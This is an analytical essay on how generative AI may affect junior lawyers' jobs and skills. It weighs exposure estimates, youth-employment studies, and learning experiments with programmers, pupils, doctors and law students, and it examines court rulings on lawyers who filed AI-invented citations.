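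In-house legal teams' use of AI could affect juniors at law firms even if those firms never buy an AI tool. In another 2025 survey that Menon cited, nearly two-thirds of corporate counsel expected to rely less on outside firms for routine legal tasks, and 82% expected to spend less on outside help with contract drafting and negotiation. If a client uses software to write a simple supply agreement, the associate who would have drafted it loses that practice, without anyone in the client's office necessarily gaining it. These figures are expectations, however, and clients have an interest in telling their lawyers that they expect to pay less.

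### What does the 44% figure measure?

At a gathering of the profession in March 2026, Singapore's Minister for Law, Edwin Tong, said that up to 44% of legal tasks "can be automated by AI" and that AI can do them faster and better. He gave no source for the figure in *Speech by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*. Menon repeated it to the new lawyers in April and credited it to the minister. The figure appears to come from a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate for the United States.

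Such figures measure exposure. Researchers take a list of the tasks that make up an occupation and judge which of them AI could do or greatly speed up, without observing law firms. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which builds a newer index of this kind, counts a task as exposed if current AI could plausibly halve the time it takes at the same quality. It warns that this "is not a prediction of job loss" and that the main ethical risk is that people will read it as one.

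So the 44% does not mean that AI has automated, or will automate, 44% of legal work in Singapore. The estimate is from 2023 and predates every model in the tests above, and a new estimate could well be higher.

Even a perfect figure for the whole profession would tell us little about juniors, because it averages over people with very different jobs. Suppose that AI could do 44% of all lawyers' work, measured in hours, and that a fifth of those hours are worked by juniors. If 80% of the juniors' work is exposed, the figure for everyone else is only 35%. The juniors would lose most of their traditional work while the profession as a whole kept more than half. (The numbers are invented, but foundational tasks do fall mainly to juniors.)

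### Are junior jobs disappearing?

Menon has twice cited research from Stanford. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from the US payroll company ADP to follow millions of workers by age and occupation. In the November 2025 version, which Menon cited at the Mass Call, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers in comparable roles grew by 6% to 9%. Less exposed industries showed no such split by age.

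The paper is better known for a larger number, which Iscenko and Millet (2026) summarise as a 16% *relative* decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations. A relative decline measures how far a group has fallen behind a comparison group, so it can be large even if few people have lost jobs.

In the August 2026 revision, with data to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the US and the UK.

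The main dispute is about whether AI caused the gap. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that a trend that began before the technology arrived can't be entirely due to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly agree. They say some of the trends diverged before generative AI, the pattern weakens when they control for education, and it is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of cause and effect.

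*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) checked the pattern against the US government's monthly household survey up to September 2026. It also found a relative decline concentrated among young workers in exposed jobs, but concluded that this does not establish a general loss of young people's employment. A relative decline can partly reflect growth among older workers. In the November 2025 figures, employment fell 6% for young workers and grew 6% to 9% for older ones, so at least half of the gap comes from growth among older workers.

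A more basic problem with applying the study to lawyers is that its 22-to-25 age group will include many paralegals but hardly any attorneys. Americans normally take a first degree and then spend three years at law school, so few are lawyers by 25. In Singapore law is usually a first degree and new lawyers are younger, but the payroll data are American. The study is reasonable evidence that something is going wrong for young people in office jobs exposed to AI, but it is very indirect evidence about junior lawyers anywhere.

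Menon also cited a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The forecast may prove right, but it isn't evidence of what has happened to lawyers so far.

The figures for Singapore's own profession suggest otherwise, though they are crude. Tong said that 6,400 Singapore lawyers were in practice, 26% more than ten years earlier, and that the number of Singapore-qualified in-house counsel had more than doubled. But most of that decade came before ChatGPT, and the total number of lawyers of all ages can keep rising for years after firms start hiring fewer new ones.

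Counting junior lawyers wouldn't show whether AI is taking their work either. About a third of those admitted in April 2026 told the courts they were likely to leave the profession within three years. If they go, the number of juniors will shrink even if AI takes none of their work. More useful figures would be the number of training contracts that firms offer each year and the share of trainees they keep on, along with the equivalent figures for England and for new associates in the United States.

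### Or will juniors do better work sooner?

Menon also gave an optimistic view. Citing the legal commentator Tom Martin, he told the new lawyers that juniors may do less of some kinds of work but more of others, and earlier in their careers. This other work would be more technical and strategic, and closer to managing legal risk.

There is some merit to the view that AI could give young lawyers other work to learn from. An associate who gets a decent first draft in ten minutes can spend the rest of the afternoon thinking about what the client should do with it. A firm could now have its young litigators work with witnesses and clients instead of doing research and administration. AI may also make legal advice cheap enough that more people buy it, which would create more matters for juniors to work on.

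I doubt there will be enough strategic work to occupy all the associates who once reviewed documents, unless the number of lawsuits rises a great deal. A lawsuit that once needed six associates for document review still needs only one strategy, and the partner will usually want to set it. In the same speech, Menon expected AI to reduce the volume and value of traditional legal work, and "perhaps for a time" to weaken demand for junior lawyers.

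The optimistic reading also answers the Law Society president's worry about jobs better than it answers Menon's about skills. If juniors move on to strategy in their first year, they still lose the research and drafting work. They might learn as much from the new work, but that would need its own evidence.

For the same reason, employment figures are a poor test of his premise. A firm could hire as many juniors as before but no longer have them do research, or it could hire half as many and give them the same work their predecessors did. Researchers need to know both how many juniors firms hire and how those juniors spend their time.

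| If this is happening | Juniors hired | Time each spends on foundational tasks | Time each spends on strategy and clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replace juniors with AI | Fewer | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Juniors move to higher-value work | About the same | Less | More |
| Juniors use AI but still do the work | About the same | About the same | About the same |

Many law firms already have much of this information, because lawyers who bill by the hour record what they work on and for how long. A researcher could compare first-year lawyers' timesheets from 2022 and 2026, ideally at firms that adopted AI early and at similar firms that adopted it late. Without that comparison between firms, the researcher might blame AI for changes caused by a slow year for litigation.

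To find out how much research their juniors still do, firms would have to record research done with AI separately from research done without it. A three-hour entry for "research" in 2022 meant searching for cases and reading them. In 2026 the same entry might mean ten minutes of prompting and the rest spent reviewing the AI's memo, or it might mean that the junior did all the research herself.

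## Does relying on AI weaken skills?

A junior lawyer who gets a memo from an AI tool in ten minutes and spends two hours reviewing it may learn as much as one who does all the research herself, or almost nothing. To find out which, researchers have to test what people can do without the AI, and several teams have done so with programmers, school pupils, doctors and, in one case, law students. People generally learn less from a task when they let AI do it for them, but those who use AI to understand the material often learn as much as people working without it, and sometimes more. There is much less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have, and most of it comes from studies of a single medical procedure.

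### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. They all then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

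The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about three quarters of the people who worked without AI. The AI users weren't significantly faster, although all of them finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

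The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find what is wrong with a piece of code. Of these experiments' results, this one comes closest to testing Menon's claim about checking, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break down the scores by question type. They think the group without AI learned more because it made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the median AI user ran into one.

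The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. A partner who uses AI to get by in an unfamiliar area of law might therefore learn as little about it as a junior would.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
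|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

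The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Nobody assigned the participants to these rows, so the scores don't show that AI is harmless to people who use it thoughtfully. Someone who asks about concepts would probably have scored well anyway. The averages also compare the better half of the AI group with everyone in the group without AI, whose own better half must have scored above that group's average.

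The four people in the bottom row took the longest and learned the least. That should worry anyone who plans to have AI check AI, though four is a very small sample. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so typing doesn't seem to be what helps people learn.

The experiment's main weakness is that it lasted about an hour. Participants were told to finish as fast as possible, earned a flat $150 and had no reason to care whether they understood Trio. A junior lawyer who expects to meet the same issue next week has more reason to learn. But the participants at least had to think of a question to ask the assistant, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which need even less human participation, to do more harm.

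The researchers also had trouble getting people to go without AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings.

### School and university students

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a tutor version of the same chatbot. The tutor's prompt included the correct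 solutions, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but not answers.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group on the practice problems, then 17% lower on the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group on the exam. The tutor's safeguards therefore removed the harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than those with a textbook.

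The 17% here is relative to the control group's average, so it is a much smaller effect than the 17 points in the Trio experiment. The control group averaged 32% on the exam, and the group given the ordinary chatbot scored about 5 percentage points lower, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

The harm has two obvious explanations. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers, so it could have taught pupils the wrong method. Or pupils could have used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the crutch was the main problem, partly from how pupils used the chatbot, since their most common message was "What is the answer?"

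AI has become far more accurate since 2023, which would have fixed the problem if wrong answers had caused it. But a pupil who can always get the right answer by asking has even less reason to work it out. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot also didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

The main weakness is again the short interval. Pupils took the exam straight after practice, so it measured how much they learned from one session rather than how good they became at mathematics.

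In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Pupils began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare score changes between those who had started and those who had not. After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

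This is the best available evidence on the timescale Menon is talking about, but nobody assigned these pupils to use AI. A pupil who was losing interest in school might start using AI and do worse in exams for the same reason. Comparing changes instead of levels deals with fixed differences between pupils, but not with a drop in motivation at about the time a pupil starts using AI.

Experiments with university students have had better results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. They then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, and the gain was still there after a week. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer,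 Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found a benefit in an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam.

Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. That helps students learn about the topic, but it doesn't obviously help them learn to write. A test of knowledge would measure what they learned but not the effect of having less practice at putting an argument together. Lawyers need both knowledge and writing skill, and Menon lists drafting among the foundational skills.

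### Doctors who already had the skill

Most of these experiments concern people learning something new. Skill decay is harder to study because researchers need people who are already good at something and a record of how well they did it before AI arrived. Colonoscopy provides both. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals record the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

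Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known result in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using it for some procedures. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 such procedures in the three months before AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

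A drop that large in three months invites suspicion. According to the review, the study compared two periods without randomising anything, so a trend, a seasonal effect or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of it. The mix of patients is a particular worry because, once a clinic has AI, someone decides which patients get the procedure without it, and those patients may differ from earlier ones. The researchers still found an effect after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

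A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a simpler measure because no laboratory has to confirm the type of polyp. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's rate between the first phase and the last.

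The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were using AI for some procedures but not others when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. This would be some comfort to doctors but less to lawyers, who are unlikely to give up AI and, like the Polish doctors, will mostly do some work with it and some without.

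AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. The researchers think some of them may have largely ignored it, which would have given them little opportunity to become dependent on it. The trial has other weaknesses. It had no comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement over the months could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

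There is also a little evidence on doctors who train with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with the software to doctors who had trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained doctors did better in later procedures. But the study had only six doctors.

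Outside medicine, Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues, who called AI an "exoskeleton" because non-technical consultants could do data science tasks with it but not without it. The consultants had never acquired the skill, so they hadn't lost it, but a manager who saw only their finished work could easily have thought they had acquired it.

### Law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 trial, is often cited as evidence that AI makes lawyers better. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI led the trial. According to LawNext (2025), 127 students from two law schools completed six realistic assignments, some with OpenAI's o1-preview model, some with a legal research product called Vincent AI and some without AI. Both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments and raised productivity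 on five, with significant productivity gains ranging from 34% to 140%.

The law students could use the AI during the work that the researchers marked, so the trial can't show what they learned. The Turkish pupils' practice scores also rose, by 48%, just before they did worse than everyone else in the exam. The trial doesn't show whether the law students would also have done worse in an exam.

A newer trial at Minnesota did take the AI away. For *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz recruited about 100 second- and third-year law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who had commented on a draft, describes the four tasks:

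1. The students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and write a memo explaining the rule. Half of them, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had up to an hour to write a memo applying the rule to a client's situation, without AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with AI.

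The AI users' first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they also wrote better second memos, when nobody had AI. The researchers had registered a prediction in advance that the AI users would do worse once they lost it.

Schwarcz explained the result in the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The AI users' later advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's first memo. Schwarcz infers that AI helped those students understand the rule, and that they carried this understanding into the next task.

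However, the students could also look at their first memo while writing the second, so the AI users had better notes. The statistical control can't separate better notes from better understanding, because it would remove the advantage in either case. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of what the students themselves understood. The researchers report that early use of AI did not reduce comprehension, which is a weaker claim than saying it helped, and six questions can measure comprehension only roughly.

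The students were also instructed to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. A conscientious associate would work this way, and the approach resembles the top rows of the Trio table. The study therefore offers little evidence about associates who send the summary on without checking it. Schwarcz accepts that a different design might have produced the result the researchers had predicted.

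The larger problem is that the trial tested whether students had learned a rule, while Menon worries that lawyers may lose the ability to work one out for themselves. Testing that would have required giving both groups five new sources and no AI, preferably after months of working in different ways. Schwarcz said he mainly tries to teach the skill of learning tort or contract law, rather than the law itself, most of which students forget. On whether constant use of AI erodes that skill, he said, "I still don't think we have any data on that." He remains wary of letting first-year students use AI too early.

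In the last task, however, students with weak drafts improved them with AI, but those with strong drafts tended to make them worse. Schwarcz suspects that the students with strong drafts were tired and short of time, and let the AI make precise wording vaguer. This would be automation bias rather than lost skill, since they had written the better version themselves an hour earlier. Chance may also explain part of the decline, because some of the highest-scoring drafts will have been marked generously by chance and would tend to score lower the second time whatever the student did. Everyone revised with AI, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the decline was luck.

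Schwarcz was more pessimistic about junior lawyers in a May 2026 essay with Das and colleagues. They argue that lawyers often struggle to understand AI's answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them, and that juniors struggle most. This is hard to reconcile with the trial unless it matters a lot whether juniors also read the sources.

Schwarcz thinks the Minnesota trial produced the first empirical result on how AI affects legal learning. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published another trial in which law students or lawyers worked with AI and then took a test without it. No trial of either kind seems to have followed practising lawyers for even a few months.

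### What lawyers say they fear

Surveys are more common, but they record opinions. The UK survey that Menon quoted at the Mass Call comes from *The Mentorship Gap*, which LexisNexis published in January 2026. About seven in ten respondents worried about reasoning skills, and a similar share worried about source-checking. In his April speech to in-house lawyers, Menon said that the erosion of professional skills development was the largest concern about AI in one survey. His source was the *Future of Professionals Report 2025* from Thomson Reuters. Both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell AI tools to lawyers.

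The top concern in a survey depends partly on the options offered. A footnote to the same speech lists the results of a 2026 LexisNexis survey in Australia, where the top concern was relying on inaccurate or fabricated information, at 39.3%. Leaks of confidential data came second and overreliance on AI third, at 35.7%. Loss of skill isn't among the six concerns in the footnote, so it may not have been an option.

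Supervisors see their juniors' work every week and may well notice a decline before any researcher does. Juniors may not notice a decline in their own skills. The Turkish pupils did not notice that they had learned less, although the programmers who learned Trio without AI rated their own learning higher than the AI users rated theirs.

### How much of this applies to a law firm?

The Trio experiment is the most worrying one for lawyers, because it tested adults learning professional material and the largest gap was in finding errors. But programmers who make a mistake usually get an error message within seconds, and Shen and Tamkin think this feedback taught the group without AI. A junior lawyer who misreads a case finds out only if someone senior reads her memo and tells her, and many of the new American lawyers in IAALS's focus groups had little or no supervision. If lawyers learn less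 than programmers do from working alone, they also lose less by using AI.

The school results apply less directly to young lawyers. The Turkish pupils' exam problems were very like the ones they had just practised, so pupils who copied answers missed the practice they needed ten minutes later. Legal problems are rarely so similar to each other. But junior lawyers probably face the same temptation to ask for the answer, because they have deadlines and the AI's answer is usually good enough to send. The Chinese results also suggest that the damage can take a couple of years to show up fully, in which case a three-hour trial with law students would not show its full extent.

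Colonoscopy is the furthest from legal work, because spotting a polyp is a quick visual skill and a doctor can't stop mid-procedure to look something up. An experienced lawyer's knowledge of an area of law probably fades more slowly than a doctor's alertness, though no one has measured this.

All these experiments may understate the harm AI does to skills, because the participants who had it still did the task. The Minnesota students read the sources and wrote the memos, and even the programmers who delegated everything had to read the instructions and run the code. Menon was talking about AI displacing the opportunities to do such work. If a firm's software drafts the memo and sends it straight to a partner, the junior gets less practice than anyone in these trials did.

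Menon's "we should expect" is reasonable for juniors in that position, and for those who keep the task but pass it straight to an AI tool, unless their firm gives them enough practice of some other kind. The programmers who had AI write everything scored far below those who worked without it. The Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot, whose most common message was a request for the answer, did worse in the exam than those who had no AI.

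The evidence supports saying only that AI "may" erode the skills of juniors who use it and also read the sources. In the one legal trial, students who worked this way did better in the short run, but the long-run effect is unknown. "May" is also as much as the evidence supports for experienced lawyers, because the evidence for skill decay comes mainly from a study of 19 Polish doctors, and a Norwegian trial did not find the same effect.

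Whether Menon was right to say "should expect" about the whole profession therefore depends on how most lawyers use AI, and nobody has good figures on that. In the Trio experiment, half of the AI users whom Shen and Tamkin could classify fell into the low-scoring patterns, although nobody had told them to let AI do their thinking. But they were programmers with a 35-minute limit and no stake in the result.

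## How well do lawyers check AI output now?

Many court rulings deal with lawyers who cited cases that AI had invented. Most of those lawyers had not checked the cases, so the rulings are better evidence of poor diligence and supervision than of lost skill. Evidence on errors that take skill to catch comes mainly from tests of AI tools and from other professions.

### The duty to check

The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024), which took effect in every court on 1 October 2024, sets out the lawyer's duty. The courts are neutral about AI. Lawyers may draft court documents with it and needn't disclose this unless the court asks, but they are "fully responsible" for whatever they file. If a judge has doubts, lawyers must be able to identify the AI-generated passages and explain how they verified them. The court can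 disregard the document, take disciplinary action or order a lawyer to pay costs personally. Lawyers are also responsible for AI-assisted work outside court, according to the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Launch of Guide for Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Legal Sector* (2026).

Under the courts' guide, lawyers should confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and that any quotation is accurate. They have to use a reliable source for this, and asking a second AI tool isn't enough.

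The list doesn't include searching for authorities that the AI left out. The guide does warn that a chatbot may not account for the fact that one new case or statute can invalidate many earlier decisions, and professional conduct rules forbid lawyers to argue a point they ought to know is contrary to law. But a lawyer could do every check on the list and still miss the leading case, as in the builder's memo.

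### Two Singapore rulings against lawyers

The first reported ruling against a Singapore lawyer for citing an invented case came in September 2025. In *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen*, Assistant Registrar Tan (2025) dealt with written submissions that cited one such case to support the point that occasional loans between acquaintances are not moneylending.

The opposing lawyer told counsel that he couldn't find the case. Without the court's permission, counsel then filed amended submissions that replaced it with a real one, and blamed typographical errors. He didn't admit that the original case was fictitious until the court questioned him, and nine days later he admitted that it had come from an AI app. He said a junior who had just been called to the Bar had originally done the work. The registrar gave this no weight because counsel had offered no evidence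 for it and had a duty to supervise his junior anyway. She ordered him to personally pay the other side S$800.

Even if the story about the junior is true, it doesn't fit Menon's warning very well. The senior lawyer also failed to check, and he conceded that he should have. Tan pointed out that a simple search on LawNet would have exposed the fake case, because its name was made up and its citation number belonged to an unrelated matter. Counsel's clients still won, and the error didn't affect the result because the legal point was well established.

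A larger dispute over S$900,000 in loans led to a second ruling in March 2026. In *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another*, Justice Mohan (2026) considered two invented cases in the defendants' closing submissions. Their counsel, Goh Peck San, had engaged another solicitor, Amarjit Singh Sidhu, to help with research and drafting. Sidhu said a paralegal had written the draft and then left his firm. He had read it "about twice", corrected minor grammatical and typing errors, and sent it to Goh. Goh filed it without verifying the cases, and gave time pressure and his workload as his reasons.

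The two solicitors had noticed other problems with the draft. Goh told Sidhu that he couldn't find some of the authorities, and Sidhu said he couldn't either and advised him to leave them out. Sidhu also realised that two cases he had sent did not support the argument, but forgot to tell Goh. Mohan said the issue "fell between two stools". Recognising that a case is not on point takes some legal skill, which Sidhu evidently had.

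The solicitors offered S$1,500 and asked to resolve the matter privately. Mohan refused and ordered each of them to pay S$5,000. The sum was higher than in *Tajudin* partly because the invented cases concerned the burden of proof, a central issue in the trial.

Singapore's court rules already required lawyers to file a bundle with copies of every authority they rely on. An invented case has no judgment to copy, so comparing the bundle with the submissions can expose it without any legal knowledge. In both disputes the invented cases were missing from the bundle, and a clerk who made this comparison would have noticed within minutes.

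One of the invented cases in the second dispute would have passed a careless search, though, because it combined the name of one real case with the citation of another. Searching for only the name or only the citation would have turned up a real case. Noticing that the two didn't match would have taken care but very little legal training.

People without lawyers also cite invented cases. Mohan mentioned two Singapore decisions involving self-represented litigants, the later from January 2026. In July, *Man cites fake case in Singapore lawsuit* (Chua, 2026) reported that a magistrate had criticised a man for citing an invented case when he sought a protection order against his wife. These filings add to the courts' workload but aren't evidence about lawyers' skills.

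### A very junior barrister in England

*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, an English case that both Singapore rulings cite, is closer to what Menon fears because the barrister responsible was a beginner. She cited five cases that did not exist and summarised how each supposedly supported her argument. In April 2025 the High Court held her and her instructing solicitors liable for £4,000 in wasted costs, according to the law firm Deneys, and said that their regulators should be told.

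A more senior court considered her conduct again in June 2025. It found the conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was extremely junior and had apparently been working beyond her competence. It was also concerned about the people responsible for training and supervising her. Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the two judges, said that heads of chambers and managing partners must now take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties when using AI.

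A more experienced barrister might have been suspicious of five unfamiliar cases that all supported her argument. But even a beginner can look up a case, and her solicitors could have done so too. The June court's concern about supervision therefore seems well placed, and telling supervisors to do their job would help even if juniors' skills were no worse than before.

Another English firm blamed a member of its administrative team after it cited two invented cases, according to Legal Futures' *Law firm that cited fake AI-generated cases to pay wasted costs*. The lawyers in the two Singapore cases similarly blamed a new junior and a paralegal. This excuse is convenient and may not always be true.

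If it is true, AI has made supervision harder. Supervisors used to be able to tell from the first page that a legal argument by someone who didn't know the law needed work. With AI, the same person can produce a polished draft with correctly formatted citations. Sidhu read the paralegal's draft about twice and corrected only grammar and typing errors, as people do with work they already trust.

### What the case counts measure

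Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited list of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin generally includes a case if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some cases where the use of AI was only alleged. Many of the listed cases resulted in a warning rather than a penalty.

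Most of the people on the list are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October and found 1,492 American entries. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The split was about the same in June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Lawyers account for a smaller share of the cases on a British list kept by a barrister. The list reached 100 entries in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributed 64% to people or companies without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their teams, with the other 18% mixed or unclear. He includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the percentages don't show which group makes more mistakes.

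The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the total of 587 is roughly one entry for every 2,200 of them. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. The list also doesn't record lawyers' experience, so it can't show whether juniors do worse than seniors.

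Charlotin's count has begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Some of the fall could be due to delays in finding recent decisions, and judges may also be less inclined to remark on something that is no longer new. But AI use has kept spreading. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates at American law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

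Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, the decline doesn't show that lawyers have become better at checking. They may be checking as badly as before but filing fewer fake cases because the AI invents fewer.

### Errors that are harder to find

Citing a real case that doesn't support the argument can do more damage than citing an invented one, and courts sometimes catch lawyers doing it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer whose court filing attributed quotations to real decisions that did not contain them. When someone pointed this out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 people, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The court ordered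 him to pay $2,500.

To fix the filing properly, he would have had to read the decisions and compare them with his argument. He could presumably have done this, so even here the problem may have been a lack of effort. But judges usually can't tell whether a lawyer who misdescribes a case misunderstood it or never read it, and they can impose a penalty without knowing.

Errors of this kind are common in the records. Social Science Space found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type of incident up to mid-December 2025, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. A small sample from Charlotin's list suggests that misrepresentations usually come to light in filings that also contain fabrications. Among its 50 newest entries in early April 2026, 15 involved a lawyer, and in 13 of those the filing contained something invented. Eight of the 15 misrepresented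 a real case or rule, and seven of those eight also contained a fabrication.

The more likely explanation is that the fabrication gets the filing caught, though AI may instead tend to make both kinds of error in the same document. An opponent who can't find one case has good reason to read all the others closely, but nobody has that reason when every case is real and only slightly misread. None of the 15 entries was for leaving out a decisive authority.

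Costs rulings are also unlikely to reveal mistakes that went unnoticed or that lawyers fixed in time. In *Tajudin*, Tan explained that a court has no basis for ordering a lawyer to pay costs personally unless the misconduct caused the other side unnecessary expense. A lawyer who finds an invented case in his own work early enough may therefore owe nothing. If he misreads a real case and his opponent never notices, the opponent won't ask for costs over it.

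Much legal work never reaches a court, where the other side's lawyers are paid to find mistakes. Nobody has that job when a lawyer gives a client a research memo. If the memo omits the leading case, the client may not find out for years, or may drop a good claim and never find out.

Tests of AI tools can at least show which errors lawyers have to catch. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They searched real legal databases before answering, so much of the risk was that they would cite real sources that did not support their answers.

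Those products are long out of date, but specialist tools still make errors. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 117 identify the AI tool, and Vaquill estimates that in 30 to 40 of these it was a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026 a federal appeals court disqualified a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. Charlotin lists the case as containing false quotations from case law. The same month, Menon told in-house lawyers that legal AI tools still hallucinate and do worse on novel questions and on research covering several jurisdictions.

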